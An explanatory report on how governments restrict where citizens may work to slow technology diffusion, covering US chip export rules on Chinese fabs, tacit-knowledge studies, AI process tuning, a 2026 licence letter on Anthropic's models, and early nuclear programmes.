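# Restricting where citizens may work as a tool of technology competition

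## What work restrictions are and why they target know-how

In October 2022, new US rules required the country's citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping Chinese factories to develop or make advanced chips. An American engineer at a Chinese maker of such chips had to choose between the job and US citizenship. *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms* (Gordon, 2022) reported that the rules could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives. Several of them had worked in the US chip industry and become citizens before returning to China, according to *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle* (Cao).

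The October 2022 rule is a work restriction, which is a rule that limits the jobs, services or journeys a state's own citizens or residents may undertake for a foreign party. Some work restrictions forbid a job outright, and some require a licence for it. Others, called exit controls, require a person to get official permission before travelling abroad. Governments adopt these rules to slow capability diffusion, the spread of the ability to build or run a technology from one country or firm to others. They applied such rules to nuclear and rocket experts decades before applying them to chip engineers, and in 2026 China restricted travel by its own AI specialists.

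Most export controls apply to items, such as machines or software files, but a work restriction applies to a person. According to K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022), a law firm's note to clients, the 2022 rule can bind an American even when no US-controlled item is involved, and the provision it grew out of had covered only weapons of mass destruction. The move into a commercial industry was new. Fortune China (2022) called it the first time that export controls on China had reached people, which is probably a little too strong given the older weapons provision. US officials later narrowed the rule to focus on skill. Daily Maverick (2022) reported that they excluded clerical and administrative staff but still covered people who maintain, repair and refurbish chipmaking equipment.

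### Deemed exports, visas and non-compete contracts

A work restriction places a duty on the expert, based on the expert's own citizenship or residence. People often confuse it with deemed-export rules, which apply to whoever shares the technology and depend on the recipient's nationality. The Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. § 734.13*) counts the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. A chip company in Texas that shows a visiting Chinese engineer a controlled process specification may therefore need a licence, just as if it had posted the document to Shanghai.

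The deemed-export rules do not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents, according to *Deemed exports* by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US controls on civilian and dual-use goods. A Chinese-born engineer in California who gets a green card is therefore no longer covered by those rules but becomes subject to the 2022 work restriction.

Visa limits restrict which foreigners may enter a country to study or work. They can stop a foreigner from learning a skill there, but they leave the country's own citizens free to take that skill anywhere. A non-compete contract is a private promise by an employee not to join a competitor for some period after leaving. The employer can enforce it in court or waive it, and the competitor may be in the same country. Economists have measured how these contracts affect the movement of skilled workers,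 which makes them a useful comparison, but they are not part of a government strategy.

### What written instructions leave out

The usual reason given for restricting where citizens may work is that they carry tacit knowledge, which a rival cannot get from patents, textbooks or stolen blueprints. The British sociologist Harry Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot set out, or have not set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions.

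The best-known evidence comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), which traced how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure and so delivers more power than its predecessors. The laser must send an even electrical discharge through dense gas without setting off an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory announced a working model in early 1970, after two years of secrecy, and by the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. The Canadians kept little secret by then, and they published papers, gave talks and received visitors from all over the world.

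Even so, nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a journal article shows you have done something but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Two respondents had tried to learn from go-betweens who had all the particulars but had never built the device, and both attempts failed.

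The papers often left out mundane details. One laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, an electrical property that everyone at the time thought insignificant. A Canadian scientist noticed this only because he had built such lasers himself. For another model, the laboratory that designed the electrodes supplied equations for a precise curve and gave the impression that the machining had to be very accurate. One laboratory found the job impossible. Another British laboratory had filed the shape roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimated that the laboratory that struggled with the machining lost perhaps six months and £2,000 by not talking to its neighbours.

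In the later paper Collins sorts what personal contact supplies into five kinds:

- tricks that the expert keeps back, or that a journal has no room for
- details that the expert does not think to mention and the learner does not think to ask about
- things a learner has to see or feel
- habits that matter without the expert knowing it
- abilities, like speaking a native language, that nobody can fully explain

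The banister rail is an example of a detail nobody thought to discuss, and the transformer is an example of an unnoticed habit. Scientists also withheld information deliberately. The British universities saw each other as competitors, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth "but not the whole truth". Deliberate concealment is easier to overcome than the other barriers, since a good enough job offer can persuade a scientist to share what they know.

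The laser study is weaker support for work restrictions than it first appears. Of the twelve transfers Collins mapped, only four involved a longer stay, such as a fellowship or a student placement. The other eight relied on visits and phone calls, which a ban on employment alone would not cover. Collins also chose the field because it suited his argument. It was new and experimental, so few people had learned the relevant habits in training, and he says it is untypical of science as a whole.

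Collins's sapphire case spans a longer period, about twenty years. From about 1980 a group at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time when struck. Until 1999 no laboratory outside Moscow could get more than about an eighth of the Russian figure. Physicists from Glasgow then exchanged visits with the Moscow group. They learned to hang the crystal from a very short loop of fine silk instead of piano wire, to grease the thread (the Russian visitor ran it behind his ear), and above all to keep adjusting for days after they would once have given up. In June 1999 they got a comparable result. One of them then repeated it at Stanford with no Russian present, and that July an Australian group briefly reported matching it independently with tungsten wire. Collins attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. Still, a few weeks of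 joint work closed the gap, and Moscow no longer controlled the skill.

### Why a chip factory needs experienced people

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, layer by layer. ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* lists the main stages. Deposition lays a thin film on the wafer, and a light-sensitive coating called photoresist goes on top. Lithography projects a pattern onto the coating, etching cuts the pattern into the film, and ionization changes how parts of the silicon conduct. The wafer goes through the patterning stages many times before packaging, the final stage. According to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*, a typical fab holds about 1,200 tools costing millions of dollars each and takes three to five years and about $10 billion to build.

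Buying the tools is not enough to produce working chips. KLA, which makes inspection equipment, says that making a chip takes more than a thousand process steps and that defects are often smaller than 10 nanometres. Small error rates compound over that many steps. If each of a thousand steps went right for 99.9% of chips, and errors were independent, only about 37% of the chips would work. At 99.99% per step, about 90% would. Engineers call the share of working chips the yield, and much of their work is raising it.

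They do so by adjusting recipes. A recipe is the list of settings for one step on one machine: pressure, power, gas flows, temperature and so on. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, put the possible combinations for a plasma step at potentially many trillions. Each trial costs more than a thousand dollars, so engineers typically test only about a hundred, and their skill lies in choosing which ones. The team, from the US toolmaker Lam Research, built a game in which players had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in a simulated wafer as cheaply as possible. To make the same progress, three engineers with more than seven years' experience spent roughly half as much as three with less than a year. The best engineer finished for $105,000. Three optimisation algorithms, starting with no knowledge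 of the process, beat that figure in only 13 of 300 attempts. The experiment was small, with six engineers and one simulated step, but the gap between seniors and juniors is what one would expect if much of the skill comes from practice.

Experience also matters at the level of the whole plant. *AppliedPRO* (2023), a paper on software from the toolmaker Applied Materials, reports that developing a state-of-the-art process can take years because so many settings have to meet several targets at once. Hatch and Dyer (2004), in *Human capital and learning as a source of sustainable competitive advantage*, studied why some chip plants keep learning faster than others and found that investment in firm-specific skills had a significant effect. Even a good engineer hired from elsewhere would arrive without those skills.

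AI has improved since the Lam game, in which the algorithms failed because they had no knowledge of plasma. Language models start with a good deal of textbook knowledge. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026), OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 tuned a simulated process that grows films one atomic layer at a time. The agents reported success in all but one of about 200 runs, although the settings they chose varied a lot from run to run. *VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from ShanghaiTech University, presents an agent that edits lithography recipes and records lessons from each trial. With ten trials per case, it cut the average worst printing error from 20.2 to 10.5 nanometres, while a conventional optimiser barely changed it. The test layouts came from a free academic kit for 45-nanometre chips, which are far less advanced than advanced-node chips,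 the logic and memory chips above the technical thresholds in the US rules.

Factories use such systems too. 上海经信委's *AI驱动Run-to-Run智能工艺优化，赋能先进半导体装备提质增效* (2026), a notice from Shanghai's economic commission, describes software from the Chinese toolmaker AMEC that retunes etching machines as their parts age and their chambers drift. Engineers used to do this by experience. Tuning that took weeks or months now takes seconds, according to the notice, and the software runs on dozens of production lines. Fault diagnosis is getting faster as well. In *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems*, Hu, Marandi and Modarres (2026) cut the time an engineer spends on each fault from 72 minutes to 18.

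None of this makes experienced staff dispensable yet. AMEC's software learns from past recipes and wafer measurements, so somebody had to run the process first. In *AI and the future of epitaxy*, Bastiman and Lorente (2026) write that growing crystals of gallium nitride, a material for LEDs and power electronics, still relies largely on operators' unwritten knowledge, though Bastiman and Lorente sell software meant to reduce that reliance. But a fab that loses its senior engineers in 2026 has better ways of coping than one that lost them in 2022.

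### From a resignation to a delay

A work restriction can slow a rival only if several conditions hold. The people it covers must have a large share of some critical know-how, and colleagues outside the restriction must lack it, or the rival will still have the skill. Enough of the people covered must comply. Over-compliance, in which people give up lawful work because a rule is unclear or they fear the penalty, can push the losses beyond what the rule requires. The skill must also take a long time to replace or relearn, and its loss must be what holds up the project.

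A rough formula puts these together:

delay = s × c × T − W, or zero if that comes out negative

Here *s* is the share of critical know-how that only covered people hold, *c* is the share of those people who leave, *T* is the time needed to rebuild the whole skill from nothing, and *W* is the time the project would wait for something else anyway.

In an example with invented numbers, two fabs each employ ten covered engineers, who hold half of the fab's know-how in etching. Eight of the ten resign. Rebuilding all of a fab's etching know-how would take 30 months, so each fab needs 0.5 × 0.8 × 30 = 12 months to recover. Fab A has all its machines in place and is waiting only for its etching recipes, so it starts production a year late. Fab B is waiting 18 months for a lithography machine. Its remaining engineers relearn etching six months before the machine arrives, so the resignations cause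 no delay. If the machine had arrived after five months, the resignations would have delayed Fab B by seven months. If AI tools cut the rebuilding time from 30 months to 10, Fab A's delay would shrink from a year to four months.

The formula's weakest assumption is that know-how is lost in proportion to the number of people who leave. The TEA laser suggests otherwise, since one practised builder could be enough to teach a laboratory. Suppose three covered engineers know a procedure and each has an 80% chance of leaving, independently of the others. The chance that all three leave is about 51%, and with ten such engineers it falls to about 11%. A fab can lose most of its American staff and keep nearly all of their skills, provided someone who knows each procedure stays and has time to teach. It can also be stuck after losing one person, if nobody else knows a procedure. Departure counts are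 the easiest figures to find, but on their own they are a poor guide to delay.

### Three questions and the comparisons that would answer them

To measure whether the restriction slows the rival down, one would need to know how the rival would have progressed without it. The closest available test is to compare firms that lost many covered staff with similar firms that lost few, all facing the same limits on equipment, using yield or the date of volume production as the measure. Comparing Chinese fabs before and after October 2022 would not isolate the restriction's effect, because the same package also tightened controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If the fabs slowed down afterwards, the lack of machines might explain all of the slowdown, or it might hide a real loss of skill, as in Fab B.

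A work restriction may push the rival to replace the lost expertise with other people, training, equipment or methods. The test is whether firms spent more on the skills the rule took away than on skills it left alone, and whether they began after the rule. This comparison matters because Lam Research, an American company under no such pressure, was also working on automated tuning, so AMEC's tuning software may not be a response to American pressure, even though it looks like one. A long record is also needed, because a substitute that performs badly for two years may leave the rival more self-sufficient after ten.

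Work restrictions may weaken safety-relevant ties, which are contacts between experts or officials of different countries that help prevent accidents, misuse or misunderstanding. Contact between two hostile countries can shrink for many reasons, so a test of this effect should compare fields the rule covers with fields it does not, for the same two countries over the same years. Counting meetings is only a start, because meetings can also build trust. In the sapphire case, the Glasgow physicists came to trust the Russian results within days of arriving in Moscow, about a year before they could reproduce them, because they had watched how carefully the Russians worked. They learned the skill through the same visits, so a rule broad enough to stop such visits would block both the skill and the trust.

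## Legal texts: what US rules forbid Americans to do

The October 2022 rule requires Americans to get a licence for particular acts, such as repairing a machine. Employment is not one of the listed acts, though people often describe the rule as a ban on Americans working in Chinese chip factories.

The rule is part of section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, from the government's continuously updated online edition, gives the wording in force on 13 August 2026. BIS amended the same part of the regulations again in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the main changes, none of which concerns the work of U.S. persons, but anyone relying on the exact wording should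 still check the current text.

Section 744.6 binds every "U.S. person". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) defines this as a citizen, a permanent resident or a protected refugee or asylee, wherever they live. The term also covers companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese engineer attending a conference in California is therefore a U.S. person during the visit.

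### From weapons work to chip work

The United States began to control its citizens' work for foreign weapons programmes in the early 1990s, under a policy called the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. Ordinary export controls had left a gap. An American could arrange for a German pump to reach a chemical-weapons plant without exporting anything from the United States. The new controls put the duty on the person. (Separate rules already dealt with help for foreign nuclear programmes and with arms.)

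The legal basis today is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government control what U.S. persons do, anywhere in the world, in connection with a short list of subjects: nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants that make the ingredients of chemical weapons, foreign maritime nuclear projects and foreign military intelligence. In late 2022 Congress widened the last entry to foreign military, security and intelligence services in general, but the list still does not include commercial chips.

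A provision of section 744.6 lets BIS notify U.S. persons that an activity "could involve" support for a weapons programme and therefore needs a licence. BIS can send such a notice to one person or publish it for everyone, and in October 2022 it published one about chip factories.

The head of export administration at BIS gave the official reasons that month. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, argued that advanced chips let AI speed up military planning, jamming and surveillance. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which tries to remove the barriers between military and commercial research, made it hard to supply one without the other. The US aim was no longer a relative advantage in such technologies but "as large of a lead as possible". The rule applied to Chinese fabs that made any of these:

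- logic chips with three-dimensional transistors, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less (half the distance between neighbouring lines in the pattern)
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more

BIS has since replaced the DRAM threshold with tests such as the area of a memory cell.

The government released the rule on 7 October 2022, and its controls on people took effect on 12 October. In answers to questions about the rule, published on 28 October, BIS excluded clerical staff and limited the controls to people who authorise deliveries to an advanced fab, make the deliveries, or service equipment there. Development and production work was covered only if it was directly related to providing or servicing specific items.

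Within days of the rule, Americans in Chinese fabs had already been asked to leave, according to press reports cited in *Just the Facts*, a note by another law firm, ArentFox Schiff. The firm found it unclear whether the clarified rule had required all of them to go, and said the answers "would have been a nice thing to know" on 7 October.

A year later, Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), a revision of the chip equipment rules, narrowed the restrictions a second time. It excluded individuals who work for companies headquartered in the United States or a closely allied country, provided that no Chinese company holds a majority stake. BIS wanted to remove a reason for allied companies to avoid hiring Americans. It reasoned that allied governments "maintain or may establish" suitable controls, so the exclusion applies even if an ally has none.

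### What the section forbids now

Section 744.6 has a broad ban on weapons work and a much narrower notice on chips. The ban, in paragraph (b), forbids U.S. persons without a licence to "support" nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes in the countries specified for each, or military-intelligence work in China, Russia and several other countries. Support includes "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may help. An American accountant who knowingly kept the books of a Chinese military-intelligence unit would need a licence, and BIS would presume that it should refuse one.

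The chip notice, in paragraph (c)(2), has no employment clause. A commenter asked BIS whether the notice included the weapons ban's broad definition of support. BIS replied that the notice covered only the activities BIS had listed in its published text (authorising, delivering and servicing).

The notice also covers only items that are not subject to US export regulations, such as a Japanese cleaning machine with little American technology in it. American items already need a licence for these fabs under a different section. The notice stops Americans from helping to supply or maintain the foreign alternatives.

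The notice covers a fab only if its owner or ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, so it does not cover a Taiwanese company's fab in Nanjing. Each building counts separately. If a building holds both an old production line and an advanced one, the whole building counts as advanced, but a building next door with only old lines does not.

Americans get only limited protection from not knowing whether a Chinese fab makes advanced-node chips. They still need a licence to supply or service listed chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology there. Delivering the most sensitive machines to anyone in China requires a licence, whatever the purpose.

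Several kinds of work are outside the notice altogether:

- clerical work, and carrying out a decision that somebody else has made to approve a shipment
- assembly, testing and packaging that leave the chip's technology level unchanged
- sharing published information or the results of fundamental research
- work at a site that only designs or develops chips and makes no advanced-node ones

Everyone else needs a licence, and for Chinese customers BIS starts from a presumption of denial. BIS has said that this, unlike a flat policy of denial, leaves room for an applicant to make a case. The eCFR lists a few situations that get case-by-case review instead, including one where an item outside the notice would do the same job. The policy has become stricter since 2023, when BIS promised a presumption of approval where an equivalent foreign product was available. A wilful violation of the export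 rules can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, which helps explain over-compliance.

### When know-how counts as an item

In these regulations, an "item" can be a physical good, software or technology. "Technology" means information needed to develop, make, use or repair something, and people can transmit it by email or in conversation. The chip notice lists categories of technology as well as machines. An American who sends a Taiwanese company's etching recipe to an advanced Chinese fab is therefore transmitting an item.

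Which rule applies depends on where the know-how came from. BIS warned in its 2023 answers that people who acquired technology in the United States are still subject to the ordinary export rules when they later release it to Chinese nationals. These rules also bind non-Americans, so a Chinese citizen who trained in Oregon and then moved home cannot freely share controlled process details learned there, even though the chip notice does not apply to that person. For know-how that an American picked up in Taiwan or Japan, the relevant rule is the chip notice.

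Tacit knowledge fits this scheme badly. A recipe is plainly information, but an experienced engineer's judgement about which settings to try next is harder to classify, especially when the engineer uses it without explaining it. On a plain reading, the rule covers tacit skill most clearly in servicing, where the work itself needs a licence and nobody has to show that information was transferred. It covers such skill less clearly in process development, the work that the Lam Research game tested.

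### Four people under the current text

Consider four people whose work relates to Chinese chips or AI. The three in the chip industry all deal with a Chinese-owned building that makes advanced-node chips.

A US citizen who develops processes for the fab does not trigger the notice merely by working there. If the engineer runs experiments on the fab's own machines and improves its own recipes, there is a good argument that no licence is needed because no item reaches the fab from outside. The argument fails once the engineer brings in a former employer's recipe, approves the purchase of a foreign machine, or helps to repair one. A senior process engineer would struggle to avoid all three for long. The boundary is also uncertain, because BIS reads "facilitating" a transfer as "to make easier by helping to bring about". A cautious lawyer would probably advise the engineer to apply for a licence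 or stop.

A green-card holder who works for the fab and services a Dutch lithography machine there needs a licence and should expect a refusal. Servicing is one of the listed activities, and permanent residents have the same duties as citizens. If the engineer moves to a building that makes only older chips, the same repair needs no licence under the notice.

**A US citizen employed by the Dutch company that made the machine** may carry out the repair that the green-card holder may not, because the notice has not applied to this engineer since November 2023. Dutch export law still applies, as do US rules on any American parts and software. The exclusion depends on the engineer's employer, so it would not protect any weekend consulting the engineer did for the fab.

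The chip notice does not apply to a US citizen who trains models at a Chinese AI lab, because training a model is neither making chips nor servicing the machines that make them. The weapons ban does apply, and it covers employment. If the lab sells a chatbot to consumers and the researcher knows of no weapons or military-intelligence use, the section requires no licence. But a researcher who knows that the model will help a Chinese military-intelligence body violates the section by continuing to work on it without a licence. As with the chip engineers, controlled technology learned in the United States is a separate problem.

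The rule targets Americans who use their skills under Chinese control. It lets Americans maintain machines in advanced Chinese fabs if an American or allied company directs the work, and that company can withdraw them if its government tells it to. A fab that loses its own American staff may therefore still get help from Americans who work for its suppliers, unless controls on the machines also prevent this.

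### Rules and bills on AI work

No general US rule forbids Americans to work for Chinese AI companies. The government came closer to one in May 2025, when BIS interpreted the weapons ban in a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. BIS warned that training a model for a company headquartered in China could serve weapons or military-intelligence purposes, and that a U.S. person who supports such training, including by contract or employment, may need a licence. The requirement still depends on what the person knows. Because the statement alerted researchers to the risk, they will find it harder to plead ignorance later, but it did not make ordinary commercial work a violation.

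The weapons ban covers military *intelligence* but not the armed forces as a whole, so an American who writes logistics software for the regular Chinese army may fall outside it, though the rules on arms may still apply. In July 2024, BIS proposed extending the controls on U.S. persons to a wider set of foreign military, intelligence and security bodies, using the power that Congress had added in 2022. As of August 2026, section 744.6 did not include this change. The latest amendment listed in eCFR dated from January 2025, and the ban still mentioned only military intelligence.

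Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, went furthest with a bill he introduced in January 2025, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have barred Americans from AI research and development in China or with a wide range of Chinese institutions, and banned trade in AI technology with China in both directions. Congress has not passed it. Under such a law, the researcher with the consumer chatbot would have to resign, and a joint paper with a Chinese university might be illegal.

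The main new AI rule of 2026 concerns hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to foreign data centres that will rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also formally ended an unenforced Biden-era rule that, according to Morrison Foerster, had created a control category for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The new rule may leave an American at a Chinese lab with less computing power, but it does not change who may work there.

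### The licence letter on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government used the same power of individual notice against an American AI company. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic on 12 June, requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The letter expressly covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for every customer.

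The letter was a deemed-export control that placed the duty on the company, but it affected the staff concerned much as a work restriction would. A British researcher on a work visa in San Francisco could not lawfully receive a model they might have helped build, while a Chinese-born colleague with a green card could.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, a second letter lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes this letter. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew all the controls, so the first letter is no longer in force. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that a licence was no longer needed,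 including for deemed exports.

The legal theory behind it remains open. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that sending a prompt to a model and reading the answer does not "release" technology, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. BIS itself said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The government would likely reply that a user can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers (distillation). The essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, which the deemed-export rules leave out even though a determined engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

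The essay does not apply this argument to employees who handle the weights directly, because giving someone the weights probably does release technology. The government's case was therefore strongest for foreign staff at AI labs, and a later letter limited to them would be easier to defend. Such a letter could also come with little warning, since BIS Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the earlier letter had not been reviewed by other agencies and had not needed to be (S&P Global, 2026).

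### Objections and replies

One objection to the chip notice is that Congress never authorised it. The 2018 Act lists weapons and certain foreign services, but not factories that make phone processors. A commenter told BIS that no allied government had informed its citizens that advanced chip work in China could in itself support weapons of mass destruction. In its 2023 reply, BIS did not name an ally that had, but pointed to the new exclusion for people at American and allied companies. Elsewhere in the rule, it maintained that advanced chips are critical for developing such weapons. That is credible for supercomputers that simulate nuclear explosions, but less convincing for a whole class of factories whose output mostly has other uses. A court might never rule on this objection, because the Act exempts export controls from the usual procedures for challenging a regulation. A challenger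 would have to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers or violated the constitution.

The constitutional argument starts from free speech, since explaining how to etch a wafer is speech. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court gave the government considerable room to restrict speech when it upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even for peaceful ends. But the Court tied its ruling closely to terrorism, and Chinese chip companies are not terrorist groups. An older appeals court decision, *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), is closer in subject because it concerned missile know-how supplied to a French company. The court accepted that the government may control technical information, but where the information also had peaceful uses, it required that the exporter know, or have reason to know, of the forbidden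 use.

Section 744.6 seems written with free-speech limits in mind. It leaves out published information and fundamental research, and BIS confirmed in 2023 that the controls depend on what the person knows. Teaching a public course on plasma physics is safe. Someone who privately coaches an advanced fab would have to win on a free-speech claim, which would probably fail if the coaching passed on specific controlled technology.

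Companies also complained that the rule was vague. They asked BIS for a list of the fabs covered, and warned that without one they would abandon lawful deals. BIS shared this concern. It preferred to name companies on the Entity List, the public list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods, but would not promise a complete list. It offered opinions on individual fabs and expected the problem to shrink as guidance accumulated, as it had under an earlier rule on military customers. Uncertainty about which fabs are covered is probably a bigger problem for outside suppliers than for engineers inside a fab, who usually know what it makes. The engineers' difficulty is knowing which parts of their job count as authorising or servicing.

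The rule also treats colleagues unequally, since a German and an American can do identical repairs for the same Chinese employer and only the American needs a US licence. Moving abroad does not remove this requirement, because it is based on citizenship. Many of those affected were Chinese-Americans, though a discrimination claim would ordinarily need evidence that the government intended to burden them because of their ancestry. Supporters can answer that US sanctions law also applies to citizens abroad, and that a rule limited to people inside the United States would miss the engineers it was meant to cover.

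The speed of the change is harder to defend. Engineers had five days between the rule's release and when the controls on their work began. Export rules of this kind are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public first, so the first formal chance to object came afterwards. Some multinational companies obtained authorisations to keep operating in China. But an American employed by a Chinese fab could apply for a licence that BIS presumed it would refuse, and did not yet have the answers that might have shown the work was lawful.

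## Historical cases: nuclear experts

The nuclear cases are old enough to show what the restricted experts and the rival states did next. They are hard to interpret mainly because a bomb also requires fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that explodes. Making it takes reactors or enrichment plants that usually cost far more than the design work, and states guarded the material as well as the people. A bomb programme may therefore have been slow because its engineers lacked skill or because they were waiting for plutonium.

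### The argument that bombs need experienced builders

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) that bomb design depends on tacit knowledge. They say that if all designers stopped work for about two generations, anyone who then wanted a bomb would in a sense have to reinvent it, even with the old drawings.

Part of the evidence is that the first bomb designers badly underestimated the job. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Physicists already understood most of the theory in 1943, and much of the extra work was practical, such as casting explosives that would squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides (implosion).

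MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said that they relied on judgement learned from older colleagues and from tests, and that computer models only approximate a real explosion. Dennis estimates in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that US laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. Some of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress experience. Most of the interviewees had worked on compact modern warheads, which leave less room for error than a crude bomb.

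The history of national programmes does not depend on what designers say about themselves. MacKenzie and Spinardi give these approximate dates:

| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Extensive contact with an earlier bomb team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No |
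| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No |

Scientists in the later programmes knew that a bomb was possible, and some had excellent information, but none of these programmes was faster than the first. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, gave the Soviets a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, recalled that his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments.

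These dates include the time each country spent making fissile material. Livermore, an American laboratory that opened in September 1952, avoided that delay because it could draw on the national stock. It could also use the written records of Los Alamos, but few of its staff had designed a bomb, and the two laboratories got on badly. Its first two tests, in spring 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Livermore had no success until March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. That is the best available measure of how much delay inexperience alone can cause, though it is probably too high, since Livermore had chosen an unusual design instead of copying one that worked.

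The main objection is that the Soviet Union, France and China all got the bomb without experienced builders, and first tests outside the United States seem to have worked every time. An American experiment in the 1960s also suggested that design was easier than the laboratories implied. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible implosion design, but they never had to build it, and when they proposed a test, the laboratory's experts told them the likely result.

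Experience seems to matter more in building than in designing. China reportedly gave Pakistan a tested bomb design, but Pakistan still took several years to master implosion. A US official said that having the recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but after about fifteen years it had no settled design. It was short of both skilled staff and enriched uranium, and it is unclear which shortage mattered more. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme but will probably slow it, which fits all these cases.

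### Britain after the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Britain is the only country in the table whose designers had worked on an earlier bomb. More than twenty British scientists had been at Los Alamos, and their government expected to keep working with the Americans after the war.

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The original bill provided for some exchange of scientific information with other countries. The Restricted Data blog post *Liminal 1946* (2013) traces the strict secrecy clause to committee changes in April 1946. Under the final Act, passing on "restricted data", which included civilian as well as military information, could carry the death penalty, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*.

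The Act stopped Americans from helping, but it could not stop the British veterans from working for their own government. They lost access to their American colleagues and to their papers, which they had agreed to leave at Los Alamos. Back in Britain they wrote a working manual from memory. Fuchs was especially useful because he had memorised so much for the Soviet Union and had secretly taken documents with him.

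Britain began planning its bomb in January 1947 and tested it on 3 October 1952, according to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*. The veterans could list every component but did not know how to make some of them, nor how to make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium. The explosive charges shrank unevenly as they cooled, and the team filled the gaps with PVC adhesive tape. Britain had meant to copy the Nagasaki bomb, but the team thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon, and then feared that final assembly in the air might set off a chain reaction. In 1950 the project's leader, William Penney, reluctantly changed the design of the core.

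The cut-off probably delayed Britain by less than the gap of almost six years suggests. The Soviet Union took about four years with no Los Alamos veterans on its staff, so Britain's slower pace must have had other causes. Stalin gave his project very high priority, while the British had to argue with other government bodies for skilled staff. Plutonium was also scarce, because Britain's first large plutonium reactor, at Windscale, started up only in October 1950. MacKenzie and Spinardi list plutonium supply among the problems that the project solved at the last minute. If the design had been finished earlier, it would have had to wait for plutonium, just as Fab B in the earlier example had to wait for its lithography machine.

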